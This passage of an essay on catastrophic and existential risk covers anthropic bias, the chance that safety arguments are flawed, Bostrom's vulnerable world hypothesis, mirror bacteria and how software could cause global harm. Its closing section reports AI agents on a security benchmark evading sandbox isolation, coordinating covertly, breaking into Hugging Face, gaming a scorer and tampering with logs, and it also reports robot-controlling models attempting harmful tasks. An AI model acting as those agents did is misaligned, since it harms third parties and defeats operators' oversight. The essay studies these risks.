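The 3/n rule assumes that someone would survive to record a disaster. Nobody can find human extinction in their own past, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was.

They illustrated the problem with a giant volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people. Let c be the chance of such an eruption during a million years of human evolution, and q the chance that humans survive it. Among the possible histories in which people are still alive to ask, the share that contain an eruption is

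cq ÷ (1 − c + cq)

If c is 0.5 and q is 0.1, survivors who estimate the chance directly from their history would get 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. The true chance was 50 per cent, so their estimate would be 5.5 times too low. The error grows without limit as q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

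Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the argument for an anthropic shadow leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. He imagines someone on Mars, in no danger from volcanoes on Earth, who studies the Earth's record. Suppose she compares two possible rates for an eruption that would kill all humans. If the chance were 10 per cent a century, humans would have had about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries. If it were 0.01 per cent, they would have had a 99 per cent chance. On learning that humans had lasted, she should strongly favour the lower rate. Thomas sees no good reason why someone on Earth with the same information should conclude anything different.

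He accepts that the records of surviving worlds contain too few of the eruptions that are only sometimes fatal. But long survival is also evidence that such eruptions are rare, and he calculates that the two effects cancel. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is close to the true one.

The central disagreement is over whether an observation can count as evidence if the observer could not have made the opposite one. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net learns little about small fish from catching none. But Thomas adds that if she knew the net's maker had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not determine what she learns.

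Thomas has the better argument, because if he were wrong, two people with the same facts about the Earth would have to disagree about its volcanoes. But the dispute matters less for new technologies, because his result requires a long record. Humanity has one for volcanoes but not for nuclear weapons, and certainly not for superintelligence. Ćirković and colleagues also say that the distant past generally provides little information about dangers that people create.

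### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A calculation can make up for a short record, as LA-602 did for the atmosphere, but the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from that possibility. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

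where P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only this one quantity. The other terms concern the possibility that the report is wrong.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The formula gives

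P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so more precision in the original calculation would hardly help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. If that number replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would still be one in a million.

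A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Retractions catch only some serious errors. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physicists may well do better than biomedical researchers or hospital staff.

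A calculation can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left the lithium-7 reaction out of their model. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was another source of heat.

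Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Before the American collider RHIC started up, some people feared it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

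RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored survivor bias. They allowed for it and obtained an even lower limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right about survivor bias, the omission was hardly a flaw, and their example is much weaker.

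"Probing the Improbable" considers how sure people would have to be that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The Earth then had about 6.5 billion inhabitants, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a total probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a disaster that killed everyone. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. The paper considers it too bold to assume so low a figure without further argument.

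That last probability is the weak point in their case. Plenty of bad arguments have true conclusions, so a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not mean it is dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were only one in a billion, the second term in the earlier example would be 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹², and the report's estimate would stand. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, so their formula correctly identifies where the uncertainty lies but cannot measure it.

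Critics also worry that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block a project by claiming that it threatens a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses this objection in the case of AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But claiming a high probability does not make it well founded. The formula also applies to arguments that disaster is nearly certain, and doubts about such an argument should lower the estimate.

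A second argument can strengthen a safety case if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. In 2008 Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings gave several reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Physical theory implied that they would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger from charged black holes. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments that share a mistaken assumption can fail together, as the DC-10's hydraulic systems did.

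### The case for dealing with problems as they arise

The ordinary method is to allow most innovation and respond to problems as they appear. The case for it is strong, and Nielsen (2025), who fears superintelligence, gives one of the clearest statements of it in *ASI existential risk*. He contrasts asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change with thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He gives no count, but the general picture is hard to dispute. Electrical wiring, lifts, gas boilers and anaesthetics, for example, all once killed users far more often than they do now.

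The method can work even for dangers that anyone can cause cheaply. A match costs almost nothing and could burn down a city district. Societies manage this risk by protecting the surroundings rather than changing the matches, using building codes, alarms, fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. These measures work without requiring anyone to identify every arsonist, but they are expensive. Nielsen reports that the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety as of 2014.

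Defenders can also point to a long list of mistaken alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In the late 1990s, many people feared that computers would read the year 2000 as 1900 and bring down power grids and banks. Nielsen says many people who dismiss the danger from superintelligence have these two panics in mind. The collider warnings also belong on the list, since the Large Hadron Collider has operated since late 2009 without destroying the Earth.

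This record should make anyone sceptical of a new alarm, but it is hard to turn into a base rate. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the warnings may be part of the reason that little went wrong. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer were right, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Counting every disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm would wrongly include warnings that people heeded. Even if a perfect tally showed that 50 credible warnings of human extinction had all been false, up to 6 per cent of such warnings could still be true under the 3/n rule.

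Precaution can also cause deaths. If a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year, two extra years of tests that find nothing wrong lead to 20,000 deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. These deaths attract less attention than deaths from a faulty vaccine, and families rarely sue over a medicine that arrived late. Less obviously, delay also postpones the discovery of many faults, because engineers learn about them only when people use a product in ways that no test anticipated.

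Some defenders think AI will leave time for this learning. The economist Amar Bhidé argues in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that those who compare AI with nuclear annihilation ignore how gradually technologies develop and spread. Nielsen says that, without superintelligence, he would have considerable faith in people's ability to solve problems as they came up. He disagrees with the defenders about whether institutions could keep pace with a superintelligence's capabilities.

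### When progress is abrupt

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in 37 historical technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The researchers extended each trend forward from its past and looked for events that landed far above the line. Ten events were clearly more than a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, and another five were between ten and a hundred years ahead.

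About a third of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps. Grace warns that this overstates how common such jumps are, because the group chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain one. Many of the jumps also made little practical difference. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The group found no clear jump in the performance of chess programs. AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Both cases predate the large language models of the 2020s.

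Nuclear weapons produced by far the largest jump in explosive power. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half to about twice the strength of TNT by weight. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by weight. Fission itself releases twenty million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but the bomb's figure is lower because it counts the weight of the whole device and most of the plutonium did not split. At the earlier rate of progress, the improvement would have taken about 7,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

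The same study found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so an analyst who followed only that measure would have seen nothing remarkable in 1945. In 2014 prices, an extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about 16,800 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT had cost about 10,500 dollars a ton in 1920. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to 111,000 dollars. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the casing and everything else a conventional bomb needs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people, and estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

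Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had discovered a new source of energy, the United States spent about 23 billion dollars (in 2018 prices) to exploit it, and a bomb needs a minimum amount of material to work at all. Also, by the time people realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Grace had earlier pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that people who compare AI with nuclear technology often have a different jump in mind, in which a single pile of uranium changes from almost inert to highly reactive as someone adds more of it. This happens when k passes 1. A sudden improvement in weapons over several years is no evidence that one machine could change so quickly.

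Experts who relied on the old trend could be badly wrong about the new weapon. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had once headed the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Digital History's *President Truman* quotes him as saying of the atomic project, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." In a later passage reproduced by the quotation website Quotewise, Leahy blamed his mistake on his long experience with explosives in the Navy. That experience was with chemical explosives, and it gave him no way to judge what a nuclear reaction could do.

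Nuclear physicists were much better placed than Leahy, but even they mostly came to think a bomb plausible only from about 1939, six years before the first explosion, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Governments took far longer to respond, and did not open the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature until 1968. They had that much time partly because the first bombs were few and each could destroy only a city. The United States had built just nine by the end of its 1946 tests. People could still learn by trial and error after such a large jump in destructive power because the earliest nuclear weapons could not yet end the world.

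## Dangerous technologies that physical law permits

The United States had so few bombs in 1946 partly because their material was so hard to make. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it using a difference in weight of little more than 1 per cent. Plutonium barely exists in nature, and making it in quantity takes a reactor. These difficulties come from physical law rather than government policy. Treaties and inspections have helped to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, but they work because there is a scarce material to control.

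Physical law determines what people can build and what they need to build it, whether or not anyone has thought of trying. In 1900 it was already physically possible to destroy a city with a few kilograms of metal, though nobody knew it. Other dangerous technologies may be possible today without anyone suspecting it, and they might not need anything scarce.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

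On 12 September 1933, Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if Szilard had also found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make a bomb. He calls this imaginary case "easy nukes".

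Secrecy would probably have failed. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics departments, the people it shut out would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would have been no easier, because glass and metal are everywhere.

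Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

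We were spared this by luck, and the luck had little to do with energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares the energy of a bomb with the price of electricity. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10⁶ joules, so the explosion is worth

4.2 × 10¹² ÷ (3.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 million kilowatt-hours

At a wholesale price of 5 cents each, that comes to between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars. The B83, an American hydrogen bomb, cost even less, about 8,000 dollars per kiloton in 2023 prices.

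Design may not be much of an obstacle either. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a bomb-making method so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get.

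Research could weaken that barrier too. Bostrom would discourage work on easier ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the added danger. Physics sets a minimum difficulty for making a bomb, but how hard it is in practice also depends on what people have learned to do.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because there is no way to un-invent a technology.

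Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version says that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of a "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three parts:

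- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

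He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and recovered most of that loss within a few years.

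A disaster at this threshold would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology could end humanity. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know when drastic policing or a world government might be justified, and people might accept either to prevent a disaster well short of extinction. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, but the example of easy nukes supports it much less, because bombs that anyone could make would ruin cities and many people live outside them.

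Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses "easy nukes" as an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" alone makes devastation extremely likely. This residual consists of people who would cause mass destruction even if it harmed them. The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the fraction who would. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. If 100 million people could each destroy a city, at least 100 of them would be expected to attack.

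A more destructive weapon could be just as dangerous even if it were harder to make. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, a single group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Some people want this kind of destruction. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. After 1990 its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because a large, well-funded group that wanted mass death fell far short of it.

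Making people less violent would help surprisingly little against a Type-1 vulnerability. Suppose that 1,000 people would carry out an attack, and that nobody knows whether devastation requires one attack, 1,000 or something in between. If each tenfold range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers helps only when devastation requires between 500 and 1,000 of them. The chance of that is

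log₁₀(2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10

or 10 per cent. If the uncertainty covered six tenfold ranges and there were a million attackers, it would be 5 per cent. Bostrom gives 5 or 10 per cent as his own rough estimate.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors who have strong reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because submarines carrying nuclear missiles were hard to find. He imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then escape retaliation, and each would fear that the other was about to strike, so the two governments could end up in a nuclear war even if both preferred peace.

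A Type-2b vulnerability involves many people who each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary use of fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or factory could cause that warming, but each would save money by contributing to it. Most people give little to global charity, so he suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half the world's population to do something that would be devastating if they all did it.

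A Type-0 case is an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter. A case counts only if the people responsible would have proceeded even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. A bomb that ignited the atmosphere in 1945 would be a doubtful example, because fear of a German bomb might have persuaded leaders to go ahead even if their physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition.

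### What protection would require

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. But this would not be enough if a weapon remained much easier to build than any defence against it.

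He argues that general protection would take extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. To show how far the policing might have to go, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. Such surveillance might stop someone from building a bomb at home but not a government from launching a first strike, so some dangers would also require an authority that could overrule states.

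Bostrom admits that such powers could help despots, and that political progress might end permanently if the wrong people captured a world government. Permanent tyranny could also count as an existential catastrophe, so these powers carry the same kind of risk they are meant to reduce. He does not say whether they would be worth that risk. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that someone who looks for new advantages of stronger governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's policy argument, but it does not address whether black balls exist.

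### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen concentrates on the worst of Bostrom's "black balls", which he calls recipes for ruin. A recipe for ruin is a technology that is cheap and simple to make and could end humanity, or at least kill more than about 90 per cent of people. A nuclear first strike could be a black ball without being a recipe for ruin, since only a rich state could carry it out.

Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how something simple could be very dangerous and still go unnoticed. The planet's air is carbon dioxide and its sand is magnesium, with a thin inert coating on each grain. Fires would be practically unknown, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. Even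 so, the example shows how the inhabitants could be safe mainly because of their ignorance, and how little they could learn about the danger from their long experience without fire.

A natural objection is that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. Nielsen accepts that this has some force, but points out that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years. Someone who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous arrangement. For example, physicists built a hydrogen bomb, which natural processes have never produced, within two decades of Szilard's walk.

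In *Which Future?* Nielsen argues that deep understanding is always dual use, and gives gene therapy as an example. Researchers have modified viruses to deliver gene therapies, and to improve these therapies they need to learn how viruses spread, cause harm and avoid the immune system. Nielsen argues that people who learn to control these properties for good can very often use the same control to do harm. Safety rules can restrict a particular product, but they cannot prevent the underlying knowledge from also being useful for harm.

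He calls this a heuristic and thinks that whether understanding does more good than harm overall is a factual question about our universe. The argument makes it likely that advances in science will have harmful uses, but it does not show that those uses will be cheap or catastrophic. Quantum mechanics made nuclear weapons possible, but after 80 years they still require the resources of a state.

Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true, and he thinks the answer changes over time. In 1900, even the great powers could not have threatened humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at vast expense. In 2026, he says, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost.

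Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on institutions as well as physics, just as a disease is less dangerous to a population that is immune to it. Nielsen takes this as a reason to look for better institutions before accepting Bostrom's necklaces. He hopes for surveillance designed so that the people in charge can't abuse it, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to build it.

### Mirror bacteria

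Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, because too many parts would have to change at once. But physical law appears to allow it, and it should function as well as an ordinary bacterium.

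In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the defences of humans, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

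Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the world's crops, forests and wild animals. Adamala and colleagues concluded that no one should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They estimated that the ability to create them was at least a decade away, and they supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs.

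Most of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had at first doubted that the danger was serious, which makes their change of mind more persuasive. But nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, so their case rests on general biology and on experiments with individual mirror molecules. A whole organism might behave differently.

Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, has published the main dissent. He agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms, but thinks it is too early to restrict basic research. His group took nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and no one can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He adds that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. He proposes treating the first ordinary cell built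 from parts as a checkpoint, and thinks there would still be time to make rules after that.

The research organisation RAND is less confident that waiting is safe. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's analysts see few reliable warning signs and fear that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint partly addresses these concerns, because it would come before any mirror organism existed. But it works only if the ordinary cell comes first by a wide margin and governments can agree on rules in the time that remains.

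In 2026 mirror bacteria are still hypothetical. The 2024 group does not believe anyone is now trying to create them, and several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in creating mirror life and reports that some scientists would set the limit earlier, at a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's protein-building machinery. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Experts still disagree about the size of the risk. Participants at a National Academies workshop said both that natural barriers might stand in the way and that research was needed to narrow the disagreement.

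Mirror bacteria came closer to Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability than to a recipe for ruin. Well-meaning researchers were working towards them, and most had not recognised the danger, but making one would be expensive and difficult. The case also shows that scientists can notice a possible black ball early and decide against making it, without anyone having to wear a surveillance camera. That is easier when only a few expensive laboratories could make the technology.

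### Reasons for doubt

Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. This is some evidence that such recipes are rare, but the 3/n rule shows how little it can exclude. If people have made 10,000 important inventions without finding a recipe for ruin, the rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. At the higher rate, the next 10,000 inventions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including one. The rule also applies to identical trials, but inventions differ, and a record made up mostly of ploughs and steam engines may be a poor guide to synthetic biology.

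Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In 2018 he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage, but that he had never seen a data series showing it. Overcoming Bias also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Kelly's claim is hard to refute, though it sounds wrong. In 2015 an airline pilot deliberately crashed his plane in the Alps and killed 149 other people, and an arsonist in a crowded Roman building might have killed as many. Anders Sandberg, who has worked with Bostrom, compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found nuclear bombs roughly level with the AK-47 rifle. He found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

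Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it does not predict a steady trend. A chart of explosive power drawn in 1935 would have given no hint of the atomic bomb. This answers Hanson's objection, but it also means that data gathered beforehand cannot support the hypothesis, so both sides must rely on judgement about what nature may contain. Nielsen suspects that such judgements depend heavily on a person's training, with physicists and biologists more used than economists to simple rules that produce violent surprises. This difference may explain the disagreement, but it does not show which side is right.

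Defences also improve. Vaccines, disease monitoring and clean indoor air all make the world less vulnerable, and Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. Nielsen cites the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so a frightened society might be able to protect its buildings against disease. But protecting buildings would not protect farmland, and defences often have to reach everyone, while an attack can start in one place. Nielsen expects defence to lag because it tends to move only as fast as institutions do, though some defences are quick and cheap.

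Perhaps the best objection comes from Nielsen himself, who points out that people will never invent most of the technologies that are possible. Proteins contain 20 standard kinds of amino acid, so a chain of only 100 can take

20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰

different forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Limits on computation rule out checking them one by one. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn, continued research will eventually reach it, and this does not follow. A lethal technology could be possible and remain undiscovered for as long as there are people to look for it.

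The objection is weaker for dangers that lie close to something useful, because researchers do not search at random. They came near mirror bacteria, for example, while seeking better drugs and a better understanding of life. Physical law permits more dangers than anyone will ever find, so the risk depends on where people look and what they do when they find something.

These dangers don't depend on AI. Szilard's imaginary bomb needs only a battery, some glass and some metal, and biologists were approaching mirror life before AI could do much to help them. Faster research, whether by people or machines, would produce both dangerous and protective discoveries sooner, and might produce some that slower research never would. It would also leave governments less time to respond to each discovery before someone used it.

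## How a computer program could cause harm on a world scale

Many people find it reassuring that software has no body, so a program that discovered a lethal technology would have no hands to build it with. They are also reassured that someone can turn off the computer the program runs on.

People have often caused enormous destruction without doing any of the physical work. President Truman approved the use of the atomic bomb, and others built it, loaded it and dropped it. Software can also act through existing equipment. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet ruined about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing the speed at which they spun.

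Neither example settles the matter. Truman commanded armed forces that were used to obeying presidents, and skilled people designed Stuxnet for one plant. A program can affect the world only through people, machines and organisations, and any of them may refuse, break down or raise the alarm. Having no body is therefore an obstacle, but how much of one depends on what the program is doing.

### Adviser, controller and agent

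A program might contribute to a disaster by advising people who want to build a weapon, by running physical equipment, or by pursuing aims of its own.

A program that gives advice needs no body, because its users can act on what it tells them. The fear is that a good enough program could have shown a group like Aum Shinrikyo its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This falls far short of showing that a novice with a chatbot could start a pandemic. Laboratory work also requires materials and practical skill, which written advice cannot supply.

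Programs can also produce designs for others to make. Factories make machine parts, computer chips and DNA from files that customers send, and the people who fill an order may not know its purpose. Suppliers can check their customers and turn down suspicious orders, but they have to be able to recognise a dangerous design.

Programs already control power grids, chemical plants, aircraft and much other equipment. Very little of this software is general-purpose AI, and the research group Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots follow fixed scripts or have a human operator. But *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot and any internet-connected device, as they can now use any digital tool.

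A controller can do harm when it misreads a sensor, an intruder takes it over, or it obeys a bad instruction. In September 2026, the testing company Robocurve connected leading AI models to real robot arms and asked them to do five tasks that a safe robot should refuse. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted four of the tasks in 158 of 160 trials. The fifth task was stabbing a baby doll, which Anthropic's model refused every time, while OpenAI's never refused on safety grounds.

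Accidents with equipment are usually local, but they can spread around the world if many systems share the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. This failure was worldwide but nowhere near existential, and engineers had most of the machines working again within a week or so.

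*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an agent can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, unlike the rogue machines in films, which are usually both. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more of them if nobody switched it off and if it had more material, so it would have reason to disable people and take the resources they live on. The same reasoning applies to many other goals. However, the paper adds that whether a capable system must seek power depends on the system and the constraints it works under.

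An agent like this could cause harm in any way that an adviser or a controller could. It could persuade or pay people, break into machines, and order things it had designed. A sufficiently general system might be an adviser, a controller and an agent at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face against OpenAI's wishes. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research and two staff members of the evaluation group METR later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board.

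Nobody had authorised the message board. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep them apart. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language page on METR's findings, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents later joined the attack.

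OpenAI at first reported that the agents had aimed to steal the solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), however, the investigators found that the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR's report quotes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

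The break-in is strong evidence that software can reach far beyond where its operators put it. It also supports the idea that harmful behaviour needs no hostile goal, since the agents were trying to get a better score. But the break-in stayed inside computers, and it did not cause a lasting loss of control, since the operators were still free to hold an inquiry and investigators could read what the agents had written to one another.

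### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

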